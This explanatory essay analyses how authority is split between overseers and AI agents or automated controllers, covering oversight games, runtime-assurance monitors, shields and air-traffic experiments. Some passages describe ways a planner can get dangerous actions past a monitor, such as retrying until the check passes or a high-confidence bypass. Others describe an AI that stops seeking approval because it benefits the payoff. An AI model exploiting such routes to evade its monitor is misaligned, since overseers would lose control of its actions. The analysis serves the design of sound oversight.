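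The human then learns the full version number. The human still refuses on 1.0 but allows the code to run on 1.1, where the average payoff is now positive. Asking about type A code used to protect the pair from the −2 on version 1.1, but the human would now allow that run and would still block the run worth +1 on 1.0. Asking about type A is now worse than running it, so the AI asks only about type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the AI had kept asking every time.

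Extra knowledge can make a human and an AI better off together while making the AI less deferential. Garber and colleagues show that better information for either party never lowers the best average payoff the two can reach, but it can make the AI wait for the human's approval either more often or less often. Giving the AI less information can also make it wait less, as can a wider message channel. In one construction, allowing the AI a single extra message takes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. How often an operator asks for approval is therefore a poor measure of whether a division of authority is safe.

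A designer need not always choose the plan with the highest payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, so an AI that avoids the switch to raise the payoff could be a concern. A designer might reasonably give up 0.75 per task in the first example to keep the human's veto. Garber and colleagues also leave open whether cases like these are common in practice or only possible in theory.

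The guarantee that information never hurts also requires the human to take account of what the AI's decision to wait implies. In the File Deletion game, a human who knows the AI's plan can infer from a request that the code is modern, although this doesn't change the human's answer. In other cases, if the human ignores what a request implies, giving the human more information can make the pair worse off.

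### The warehouse robot and its supervisor

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an AI agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain assumptions about the agent's and human's incentives, if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the change does not make the human worse off.

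The game was tested in a simulated grid with patches of lava. The overseer knew nothing about the agent's goal and, when it intervened, picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The pair still learned to finish the task without entering the lava. The overseer's very limited information was enough because it could see where the lava was.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which only the operator can see the danger. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. The robot can tell from its cameras and force sensors whether a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The supervisor on the floor can't see this, but only the supervisor knows how much safety matters relative to speed.

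If the shelf is damaged, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples, worth −1,000 to the supervisor, and a 20% chance that the item drops, worth −700. Otherwise nothing much happens. The average is −840. If the shelf is sound, the robot will probably save time, and the average is +430. The supervisor knows that 30% of such proposals are hazardous, and so calculates

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

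The supervisor lets the retrieval proceed because it looks worthwhile on average. The robot has found the broken bracket, but asking for a review carries a penalty of 100 for lost time, and this supervisor would say yes anyway. So the robot doesn't ask, and the stack probably comes down. This happens even though both want the same outcome and each acts sensibly given what the other does.

The supervisor is close to intervening, which becomes worthwhile with these payoffs once the chance of a hazard passes 430/1,270, or about 34%. But the robot already knows from its own sensors whether there is a hazard, and the arrangement gives it no way to use that knowledge.

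A request solves the problem if both parties understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The supervisor can then infer from the request that the retrieval's average payoff is −840, and stops it. Asking reduces the team's payoff by 100. Some supervisors might still want the item, so Tong adds a second type who would rather go ahead even with a damaged shelf, and assumes the robot considers the two types equally likely. Asking about a hazard is worthwhile if the probability that the supervisor is the cautious type exceeds 100/840, about 12%. This threshold does not depend on how common hazards are. When the two types are equally likely, the gain over never asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96 per proposal.

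A request is informative only if the robot doesn't make it too freely. Stopping a hazardous retrieval saves 840 on these payoffs, and stopping a sound one wastes 430. When 30% of proposals are hazardous, a cautious supervisor should still stop on request even if the robot also makes requests on about four out of five sound shelves. If only 1% were hazardous, the supervisor would do better to ignore all requests once the robot made them on 2% of sound shelves. Most safety margins guard against rare events, so this second case is probably closer to real supervision.

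Over repeated rounds, the supervisor can learn without any agreement about requests. In the warehouse, a sound shelf never drops a load, so the first fallen item reveals the hazard. More generally, Tong shows that the expected number of rounds before the supervisor intervenes is roughly L/η, where L is the log-odds distance from the supervisor's current belief to the intervention threshold and η is the average information per outcome. However, this means learning from accidents, which a safety margin should prevent.

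The robot can also ask when the supervisor would trust it anyway, so that the supervisor believes its next request. This policy delays the benefit by a round and requires a slightly higher chance that the supervisor is the cautious type. Tong compares it only with never asking, and the best plan over many rounds remains an open problem.

Tong argues that the same structure applies when a chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the login system and finds that the change will expose a timing bug. The executive sees only that proposals of this kind usually turn out well. The figures in both versions are invented, so the model shows how useful information can go unused but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

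### A regulator that knows only the average risk

Both games assume that the two parties want the same thing. The economist Steven Shavell studied parties that don't, namely a firm that would rather not pay for precautions and a regulator that can't observe how dangerous each firm is. Society can set a safety standard in advance, or it can let the firm choose its own precautions and make it pay for any harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four conditions that affect the choice:

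- The firm may know more than the regulator about its own risk, which favours liability. If the regulator knows more, that favours regulation.
- The firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it could cause, which favours regulation.
- Victims may not sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source. This also favours regulation.
- Administrative costs tend to favour liability, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to check everyone.

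The working paper *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) formally models the trade-off between liability and regulation. A firm spends an amount x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident would cause harm h. The social optimum minimises x + p(x)h. A firm with assets y, facing a probability q that victims will sue, instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). It spends too little on care if q is below 1 or h exceeds y, but it still tends to spend more when its risk is higher. The regulator knows only the average h and must set one standard for all firms, which is too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the dangerous ones.

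In Shavell's numerical example, the harm a firm would cause ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. The best single standard is $86.12 of care, which is the right amount for a firm that would cause $55,000 of harm. Liability alone does better than this standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard does better when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

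The best policy is often to combine a safety standard with liability. In the $80,000 case, the regulator should lower the standard to $70, which affects only the few firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability already leads the rest to spend more. If firms have too few assets or too little chance of being sued, liability adds nothing and the best standard is again $86.12.

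Shavell then assumes that the regulator also has some private knowledge, about a component of the harm that is common to all firms, and can't easily explain it, perhaps because it is too technical. The regulator can still use that knowledge to set a standard. In the example, when the hidden component is high, the regulator raises the minimum and lets each firm use its own knowledge to decide whether to exceed it. Published minimum altitudes work in much the same way. A pilot can follow one without knowing which hill or mast determined it, and can still fly higher.

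The case for leaving a safety decision to the better-informed party depends on that party having something to lose. A firm can lose its assets, although these may not cover the harm, and a pilot can die in a crash. An AI agent can't pay damages, so liability has to fall on the company that built or deployed it, and that company may know much less than the agent about the particular command that caused the harm. Liability can still make the company test its agent and choose carefully where to use it, but can't by itself ensure that individual decisions use what the agent knows.

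### Formal and real authority

Shavell's regulator sets a rule once, but many overseers have to approve proposals one by one. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why the right to refuse may have little effect. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

In their model, a subordinate looks for a worthwhile project and proposes one to a superior, who can overrule the choice. The superior learns enough to judge the projects with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. An uninformed one approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could easily be worse. Her expected gain, before the cost of finding out, is

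EB + (1 − E)eαB,

where B is the value of her favourite project and α is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

The subordinate has real authority whenever the superior is uninformed and the subordinate is not. If a reviewer understands one proposal in five and the operator understands nine in ten, the operator effectively decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the cases, even though the reviewer signs all of them. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency increase this share because both leave the superior less able to investigate.

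In this model, closer supervision can leave the supervisor and subordinate with less knowledge between them, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to learn about the projects. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from cases such as embezzlement, in which everyone knows beforehand what the wrong action is and more checking improves behaviour. Many safety margins are of that second kind, since both parties know beforehand how close is too close. Enforcing the margin strictly need not discourage a pilot from finding a good route, but a controller who second-guessed every route request might.

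Formal authority also affects what the subordinate tells the superior. If their interests differ enough, the subordinate may withhold information that would help the superior investigate and overrule it. A subordinate with the final say cannot be overruled and, in the basic model, always benefits from a better-informed superior. A superior with the power to block an action can therefore end up without the information needed to use that power well.

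Aghion and Tirole also describe ways a superior can keep some control without understanding every proposal. If some possible project would be seriously harmful, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate provides evidence that it isn't the harmful one. This works only with what they call hard information, which the superior can verify once she has it, such as a test result that a reviewer can rerun. An agent's statement that it has been careful is soft information, so it wouldn't be enough.

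Another option is contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision but loses something by doing so. She therefore tolerates small losses and steps in only for large ones. The FAA's new 500-foot rule for visual separation is similar in form, because the controller steps in only when that limit is at risk. Both the pilot and the controller can check separation against the limit, to the extent that their altitude data are accurate.

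### Moving authority as the information changes

Most of these models fix who decides before the task begins, but in a port or warehouse the better-informed party can change from one minute to the next. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes moving authority between a central control system and its autonomous vehicles as their information changes. The allocation depends on how well the central system can observe the machine that a vehicle is approaching, and on how recent and consistent the central system's data about that machine are.

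| | Machine is easy to observe | Machine is hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's data are current | Controller decides | Vehicle decides during the final approach, then reports back |
| Controller's data are stale or inconsistent | Vehicle relies on its sensors and must alert the controller | Vehicle stops, alerts the controller and waits for clearance |

A separate program checks for the conditions that trigger a handover of authority to the vehicle, such as the vehicle coming within a set distance of the machine, a mismatch between the vehicle's sensors and the central record, or an update that is too old. Authority returns when the task is complete or the vehicle detects a deadlock. The receiving party must acknowledge each transfer, so that one party always holds authority during a handover.

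Markaj and colleagues tried this in a simulation with two vehicles heading for the same transfer point. The controller's record showed the point as ready, although it was still moving. Under fixed central control, both vehicles went ahead and were stuck after 12 seconds. With the new rule, the first vehicle took over at 7 seconds, its sensors corrected the record, and the controller held the second vehicle back, after which both deliveries finished. The result was the same when the messages went through a standard industrial interface.

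This is one scenario, built to contain the problem the rule addresses. Markaj and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and assumed that the program assigning authority was reliable. The rule also depends on the assumption that a vehicle close to a machine has the better view of it. Distance is easy to measure, but it is only a stand-in for knowledge. The safest part of the scheme may be the fourth case, where neither party has good information and neither is allowed to continue.

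Another limit is that, in the File Deletion game, even a perfect measure of which party is better informed would not identify the best division of authority, because each party knows only one of the two facts that matter. Giving all authority to the human yields +1 and giving it all to the AI yields +0.5, both much less than they can achieve by dividing the cases between them.

### Which assumptions hold in a cockpit or with an AI agent

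Garber and colleagues, like Tong, assume that the two parties share a goal. In a cockpit, that is nearly true of avoiding a collision but less true of delay and fuel, since a crew may want a shorter route while the controller has other flights to fit in. With an AI agent, the developer has to achieve a shared goal and test for it. Overman and Bayati's game addresses accidental loss of control, in which people trust an agent too much or can't keep up with its decisions. It doesn't model an agent that works against its overseer. When an agent's goals are in doubt, the models with conflicting interests are a better guide.

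When the parties share a goal, neither has a reason to lie, but their reports can still be wrong. The off-switch game allows each party's observations to contain errors, but it assumes that both parties know how often the errors occur. To meet that assumption, a controller who hears "traffic in sight" would need to know how often pilots in those conditions have picked out the wrong aircraft. An AI agent adds a further difficulty, because the system that proposes an action may also write the report on whether it is safe. Hard information helps with both problems. Aircraft can supply some of it automatically, and a company can have an independent program test an agent's code, although a partial view limits what any monitor can guarantee.

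None of the games includes time pressure. Each party observes, thinks and answers while the situation stays the same. Resolution advisories exist because the situation keeps changing in the last seconds before a collision. Asking the controller would use up the time in which the pilots could still act, so they need to be given authority in advance. Working out the best plan on the spot is also unrealistic, since Garber and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds it quickly in every large case.

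The games also make refusal look safer than it is in flight. Tong gives a stopped action a payoff of zero. So does the File Deletion example from Garber and colleagues, although their general model allows a penalty for stopping. If a controller refuses a request to turn around a storm, the aircraft keeps flying toward it at several miles a minute. AI agents are often easier to supervise in this respect, because most file deletions can wait an hour and stopping halfway is usually not catastrophic. An agent halfway through moving a live database is an exception, because stopping then needs as much planning as acting.

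The burden of review probably matters most for AI agents. The off-switch game assumes that answering places no burden on the human, and Garber and colleagues note that earlier work by Freedman and Gleave found this assumption necessary for the main results of the original game. Tong sets a penalty of 100 for a request, but none for the supervisor's attention in the warehouse example. A controller's long exchange with one pilot uses radio time that other flights need. A person who must approve 1,000 commands in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each, and on Aghion and Tirole's account will approve most of them unread. Overman and Bayati included such burdens when they trained two language models to supervise realistic office and household tasks, and found fewer safety violations. But a language model played the human, so the experiment couldn't measure how a stream of requests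 affects a person's attention.

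## What a monitor with a partial view can guarantee

An independent monitor can check a drone's next move or an AI agent's next command even when nobody can verify the program that proposed it. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in the late 1990s as a safe way to upgrade control software on running equipment. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, engineers have since used the pattern in flight control and spacecraft. The design relies entirely on one fairly simple program for safety, so what it can guarantee depends on what that program can observe.

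### How the monitor and the fallback work

In the earlier example of a delivery drone, a learned planner proposes each move, the monitor predicts where the move would leave the drone, and the fallback brakes the drone to a hover if the move fails the check. A move passes only if the monitor confirms that it keeps the required distance and that the fallback could still keep the safety margin from wherever the move leaves the drone.

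The check on the fallback is easy to overlook. Suppose the drone must stay 5 metres from a wall, is flying toward it at 15 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres, so the fallback must take over while the drone is still at least 27.5 metres from the wall. A monitor that only compared the current distance with the 5-metre limit would act 22.5 metres too late.

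The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to find that boundary. Engineers can calculate the safe region beforehand and store it, or the monitor can simulate the fallback before each move. The tutorial also covers a filter that adjusts the proposed command to keep it within the safety limits, which is a gentler intervention than Simplex's switch.

The fallback never has to deliver a parcel. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it doesn't need to match the planner's abilities, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify. Simplicity matters because, according to the tutorial, methods for verifying new kinds of controller have arrived years or decades after the controllers themselves. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft works in much the same way, with a human pilot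 as the operator.

Some tasks have no fallback equivalent to a drone hovering in place. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) notes that there may be no single safe controller for AI agents that work on engineering designs over long periods. An agent that stops halfway could leave drawings and test results that no longer match. A fallback may also be safe only for a while. A hovering drone, for example, eventually runs out of battery. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that work on runtime assurance has mostly dealt with immediate dangers such as collisions, and much less with whether the vehicle can still complete its trip.

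### What must hold for the duty to rest on the monitor

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when the safety guarantee no longer depends on the operator. The guarantee must hold even if the operator sees everything the monitor can't and deliberately picks the worst proposal the monitor would admit. The preprint is an early draft and contains only theory.

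The guarantee rests on three conditions:

- Nothing bypasses the monitor. The operator has no other way to control the machine, and any proposal the monitor does not admit triggers the fallback.
- The set of actions that the monitor would admit contains no dangerous ones. An action counts as dangerous here if it breaks the margin or leaves the fallback unable to keep it.
- The fallback works from every state in which the monitor may call on it.

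The last two can each fail with some small probability, and Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of ever breaking the margin during a run is at most the sum of these probabilities. If the admission check involves no randomness, the sum is Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range the monitor considers possible, and η is the chance that the engineers' safety argument for the fallback fails. With Γ at 1% and η at 0.1%, the chance of a violation is at most 1.1%, regardless of which planner makes the proposals. A company could then retrain or replace the planner without repeating the safety argument, though a worse planner would cause more refusals.

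A rule that skips the check whenever the planner reports high confidence is enough to create a bypass. A planner that always reports high confidence would then have direct control. The planner's report can, however, safely remove actions from the set that the monitor would otherwise admit. An AI agent's assessment of its own work can therefore justify extra caution, but it can't replace the check.

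*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that separating the monitor from the fallback in a design does not make them independent. They may share sensors, power, processors or memory, so one fault could disable both. Delay can also invalidate a physical safety guarantee, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines. For an object moving at 15 metres a second, a position reading that is 0.2 seconds old is off by 3 metres.

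### When two situations look the same

Supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering that models a system as a sequence of events, defines exactly when an overseer with a partial view can enforce a rule. The supervisor can observe some events and prevent some events. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the theory's central theorem, from 1988, that a supervisor can enforce a specification if and only if the specification is controllable and observable.

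A specification is controllable if it never requires the supervisor to block an event that it has no power to block. It is observable if the supervisor never has to make different decisions after two histories that look the same to it.

Suppose a monitor controls the start switch of a factory machine that may start only when the room is empty. The monitor has a sensor on the entrance but none on the exit, so after a technician goes in, it can't tell whether the technician has left. The rule requires it to allow a start if the technician has left and block it if not, so no program could enforce the rule exactly. A sensor on the exit would solve the problem. So would a stricter rule that keeps the machine off for the rest of the shift once anyone has entered.

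A designer who relaxes such a strict rule has to choose which permissions to give up, because there is generally no single most permissive rule that a monitor with a partial view can enforce. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) explains that two specifications can each be observable while their combination is not. Suppose a warehouse vehicle can take either of two aisles toward a crossing, and the monitor can close either aisle but can't see which one the vehicle takes. The monitor can close aisle B and enforce a rule that the vehicle takes aisle A and may cross, or close aisle A and enforce a rule that the vehicle takes aisle B and must stop. If both aisles are open, it can't determine whether to let the vehicle cross.

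### How much an ambiguous view costs

The 1988 condition doesn't allow for any errors, while real monitors work with noisy sensors and tolerate a small risk. Deng, Yang and Qiu (2018), in *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation*, extended the condition to supervisors that make decisions at random with set probabilities. Wan and colleagues give a simpler limit that applies to any monitor. Take a move that is safe when a drone's path is clear and dangerous when a thin wire crosses it. For one decision about that move,

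α + β + δ ≥ 1.

- α is the false-admission risk, the maximum probability that the monitor would admit something dangerous when the wire is there.
- β is the refusal rate, the maximum probability that it refuses the move when the path is clear.
- δ is the distinguishability of the two situations, which statisticians call the total variation distance. For any yes-or-no test of the monitor's observations, compare the chance of a "yes" with and without the wire. The largest possible difference is δ. It is 0 if the situations look identical and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

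The proof uses the fact that the monitor admits the move with probability at most α when the wire is there. When the path is clear, the observations can raise that probability by at most δ, to at most α + δ, so the monitor refuses the move with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

With a distinguishability of 0.2 and a false-admission risk of at most 5%, the monitor must refuse at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.2, or 75%, of safe and useful moves. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because the proof depends only on what the monitor observes. The minimum refusal rates for other values are:

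| Distinguishability (δ) | False admission at most 5% | False admission at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 49.9% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 9.9% |

A real sensor may do much worse than these minimums. Suppose one sensor confirms a clear path 25% of the time when the path is clear, and wrongly confirms it 5% of the time when there is a wire. A monitor that admits moves only on confirmation has a 5% false-admission risk and refuses 75% of safe moves, exactly the minimum. A second sensor sounds an alarm 25% of the time when there is a wire and 5% of the time when there isn't. Both sensors have a distinguishability of 0.2. But the second stays silent for 75% of wires, so to keep the risk at 5% the monitor can admit only one silent case in 15, and it refuses about 94% of safe moves. When a monitor must keep false admissions rare, an occasional confirmation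 of safety can be more useful than an occasional alarm.

The false-admission risk is the probability that the monitor admits a move when a wire is in the way. If wires cross only one path in 1,000, a monitor that admits every move will be wrong once in 1,000 moves, although its false-admission risk is 100%. An overseer who cares only about the average error rate can therefore refuse much less often than the table suggests, as the supervisor did in Tong's warehouse. Wan and colleagues' limit applies when the monitor has to be reliable in the dangerous situation, however rare, which is usually the purpose of a safety margin.

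Repeated observations raise the ceiling on δ, but slowly. Wan and colleagues show that, in a standard statistical model with random sensor noise, the ceiling grows no faster than the square root of the number of observations, so 100 observations raise it at most tenfold. If a single observation can't distinguish the two situations at all, repeating it doesn't help.

### Asking again until the monitor agrees

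A planner that receives a refusal normally tries something else. If the monitor tests each proposal separately, this can undermine the guarantee without any bad intent. Wan and colleagues consider a test that wrongly passes 5% of dangerous proposals. If the planner submits a series of dangerous proposals and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^k

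after k tries, which is 40% after 10 and 92% after 50. The 5% is correct for any one proposal, but the planner carries out whichever proposal the test passes.

How much retrying raises the risk depends on how the test's errors are related. Retrying adds no risk if the test makes the same mistake on every proposal, but if the errors never coincide, the risks add up and reach 100% after 20 tries. An engineer who doesn't know which case applies could allow for the worst one by limiting the planner to 50 tries and each test to a 0.1% error rate. But with the confirming sensor described above, the monitor could then accept only one confirmation in 50 and would refuse 99.5% of safe moves.

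Wan and colleagues propose a different fix. Before considering any proposals, the monitor works out which states its observations can't rule out, and it admits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the true state is among them, every admitted action is safe, so the operator can't get a dangerous one through by retrying. Wan and colleagues prove that controlling the error rate for the whole set of admitted actions is necessary and sufficient to protect the monitor against every possible operator. The original form of Simplex is a special case in which the monitor sees the full state and the operator makes one proposal at a time.

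The range of possible states needs the same care. If a monitor combines 13 measurements, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges will contain their true values only 51% of the time. So the engineer has to set one range for all the measurements together.

The proof also assumes a single monitor. An aircraft can have several, such as a controller on the radio and a collision-avoidance system in the cockpit. One monitor's inferences may then depend on what another plans to do, and Wan and colleagues say the risk calculation would have to be redone.

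### Shielding experiments

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, which is dangerous if some errors are disastrous. A shield is a runtime monitor that removes unsafe actions from the learner's choices before it picks one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields with five learning methods on six small simulated grids. In *Obstacle*, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. In *Refuel*, a rover with noisy position and battery readings has to reach the far corner. *Avoid*, *Evade* and *Intercept* involve other moving robots, and in *Rocks* the agent has to collect valuable rocks without picking up dangerous ones.

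The shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in, given the agent's observations and actions so far. It permits an action only if the agent will still have a safe way to reach the goal, whatever it observes next. The shield needs a model that includes every possible transition between states, but the model doesn't need to include their probabilities.

Carr and colleagues gave detailed results for one of the learning methods, averaged over the six grids and 5,000 episodes:

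| | Episodes with a violation during learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield also helped the agents learn. In *Obstacle*, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while one choosing at random among the permitted actions reached the goal after about 47. In *Evade*, the shield made little difference to performance, and a random agent with a shield reached the goal only 8% of the time. Giving the agents the list of possible states instead of a shield helped less, and they still made unsafe moves.

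The zeros follow from the design, because the simulator and the shield used the same model. If the real environment allows a transition that the model leaves out, the guarantee no longer holds. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn under a shield, but not that engineers can write a complete model of a street or a company's servers. The learning methods and grids are also small by current standards.

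These results are consistent with Wan and colleagues' limit, because the shield doesn't rely on a guess about which of the possible states is the real one. In one episode of *Evade*, a faster robot was chasing the agent, and the shield blocked moves south and east. The shield still permitted scanning, so the agent used its turn to scan the grid before moving, which reduced the number of possible states.

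The list of possible states can grow exponentially, so shields are hard to compute for large problems. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divided four of the tasks into regions, computed a shield for each and permitted only the actions that every regional shield allowed. For *Obstacle* on a 10-by-10 grid, this cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. The agents again had no violations. After training, 95% of runs succeeded with either kind of shield, compared with 40% without one.

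Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu's published figures support a smaller gain than their claim that the method handles environments a hundred times larger than before. The largest environment the older method completed had 10,368 states. The largest the new method completed, among those with a reported size, had 49,235, less than five times as many. One further environment was too big for the software to count its states within the time limit. The violation counts without a shield, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those from 2022, although the earlier averages covered six tasks and the later paper covers four. They were probably carried over, so they shouldn't count as an independent replication.

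### Estimating the risk that the monitor can't see

AI agents working in a company's systems rarely come with a complete model of what could happen. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose that a monitor should instead estimate an upper bound on the risk it can't observe. It would allow an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds that bound by a set margin. The bound is the sum of three terms:

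- uncertainty, measured by how far the agent's recent behaviour has drifted from its normal pattern;
- structural bias, measured by differences in how the system treats groups of people;
- the "reality gap", meaning harm that appears only when several actions are taken together.

The paper's main example of the reality gap is an agent that makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each is below the $5,000 limit that requires a second approval, but together they total $24,000. The drift measure rises only to about 0.002, well below its alarm threshold of 0.085. A separate check on the whole plan looks for several payments to one destination that are each below the limit but together exceed it, so it blocks the fifth transfer.

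Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that they have proved or tested little of this. They call the decision rule a design principle, and the claim that the three terms cover every documented failure of the relevant kind is a conjecture. They establish that a later check can never reverse an earlier refusal within one evaluation, which follows directly from how they built the software. They argue only informally that this holds when many evaluations run at once. They ran no experiment, but they compared the design on paper with 11 failures that other researchers had recorded in live AI agents, and rated its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one.

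Marín and Chaudhary say they would rather accept false alarms than missed violations, but one setting seems to work against this. The part of the software that tunes its own threshold receives a penalty of 2 for a false alarm and only 1 for a missed anomaly. If those terms have their usual meaning, this would train it to raise fewer alarms.

A more basic problem is that the monitor has to calculate the bound from its own records. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same records, the bound is the same in both, and the monitor must make the same decision. The bound can therefore cover only risks that leave a trace in those records. In the transfer example, the trace was in the payment history, but an ordinary check missed it by looking at one payment at a time. Checking the history is an improvement, but it works by giving the monitor more information.

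### Authority that lapses when information is missing

*Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026) covers the period between approval and action. Many systems use attestation, a cryptographic proof that a program and its recorded data have not been altered since approval. Fernandez points out that authentic data can still omit the fact that matters. He suggests that an agent's authority should never carry over from an earlier approval. Before each step, a gate would have to establish that the action is justified. It could allow the full action, allow a narrower version, or stop the agent if a required fact is missing.

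Fernandez's first theorem is that attestation alone can't guarantee that an action is valid. He proves this with a case where everything the system can see is in order but a hidden fact makes the action wrong. The argument is sound and close to the observability condition of 1988. His second theorem is that a guarantee requires deciding from the full current state and stopping whenever the available information is insufficient. He only sketches the proof of this one.

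He also simulated 100,000 steps at each of several levels of visibility. When systems could see 10% of the relevant state, 42% of the actions the attestation system carried out were invalid. The new gate carried out no invalid actions and never stopped a valid one.

That result can't be right for a gate that has so little information. Wan and colleagues' inequality implies that a gate with zero false admissions and zero needless refusals must have a distinguishability of 1, meaning that it can always tell valid actions from invalid ones. Fernandez explains that the gate checks exactly the facts that determine validity in the simulation, which suggests that it had access to them whatever the nominal visibility. The published code also checks only four of the model's five factors, omitting "emergent factors", where a quarter of the simulated changes occur. If such a change made an action invalid,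 the code as printed would allow the action.

Fernandez acknowledges that the data are synthetic and that a gate will stop an agent permanently if the gate requires a fact nobody can observe. His idea of making authority expire is still useful when engineers know which facts matter. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to small drones. A person on the ground gives commands by voice, gesture or screen, and the drone's software treats each one as a request. It blocks the move if its position estimate or terrain model is too uncertain, or if its data on neighbouring drones are too old. If the full move would be unsafe, the software tries shorter versions and rejects the command only if none is safe. Nelson and colleagues report only an initial laboratory test with voice and screen commands.

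### Wider margins, more information or fewer situations

A designer who wants both few false admissions and few refusals has to change the margin, the information or the situations in which the system operates, because tuning the monitor can't achieve both.

A wider margin lets the monitor act safely without resolving the ambiguity. The drone in the earlier example needed 27.5 metres to keep clear of the wall. If its position reading could be off by 2 metres and is 0.2 seconds old, which adds another 3 metres, the fallback should take over at 32.5 metres. The drone then stays further from every wall, even when its readings are perfect.

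Adding a safety margin works when the unknown is a distance or some other amount. It doesn't help an AI agent that can't tell which of two servers holds the customer records, because no margin makes it safe to delete the wrong files. The nearest equivalent is an action that would be acceptable on either server, such as backing up the files and leaving the originals in place.

More information helps only if it concerns the fact that safety depends on. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion to Wan and colleagues' preprint, proves that some ambiguities shrink as observations accumulate, while others prevent the monitor from certifying an action no matter how many observations it collects. For example, a drone's clearance above the ground is its altitude minus the height of the terrain. More altimeter readings give a more precise altitude, but they can't establish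 the clearance if nothing measures the terrain.

The remaining option is to rule out the ambiguous situations in advance. A published minimum altitude does this for terrain. Surveyors have already measured the hills, so a controller can keep an aircraft above them without measuring the ground during the flight. The FAA's 2026 restriction on helicopters does something similar by ending visual separation in the airspace where a mistaken sighting is most dangerous. Such a guarantee fails if an excluded situation occurs anyway. In 1986, aircraft needed permission to enter the airspace near Cerritos, but the Piper entered without it.

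## Experiments with pilots, controllers and operators of automated aids

A runtime monitor's guarantee can hold whatever the operator does, but when the overseer and the operator are both people, safety depends on how well each uses the information they have. Researchers have tested this in simulators by moving the duty to keep aircraft apart between controllers, pilots and software. They have also measured in real flights how often pilots notice other aircraft.

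### Moving the duty to the cockpit by degrees

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which airline crews would choose their own routes and take over some of the duty of keeping their aircraft apart. *Air-Ground Integration Experiment* (DiMeo, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2002) reported the first detailed simulation of free flight with controllers and pilots working together in real time. The FAA and NASA linked a control room in New Jersey to a Boeing 747 simulator in California.

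Twelve controllers from the Memphis control centre worked two high-altitude sectors, and six airline pilots flew the 747 in crews of two. Staff following scripts flew the other aircraft. The controllers had software that predicted conflicts about 20 minutes ahead. In three of the four conditions, the crew had a display that showed traffic up to 120 nautical miles ahead and alerted them when it predicted a loss of the required separation.

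| Condition | Who keeps aircraft apart | What the crew may do | What the controller may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current operations | Controller | Ask for a new clearance | Direct any aircraft |
| Current operations plus display | Controller | Ask, using the display | Direct any aircraft |
| Shared separation, level 1 | Crews, unless the controller cancels free flight | Manoeuvre after telling the controller | Must warn of predicted conflicts; can take an aircraft back |
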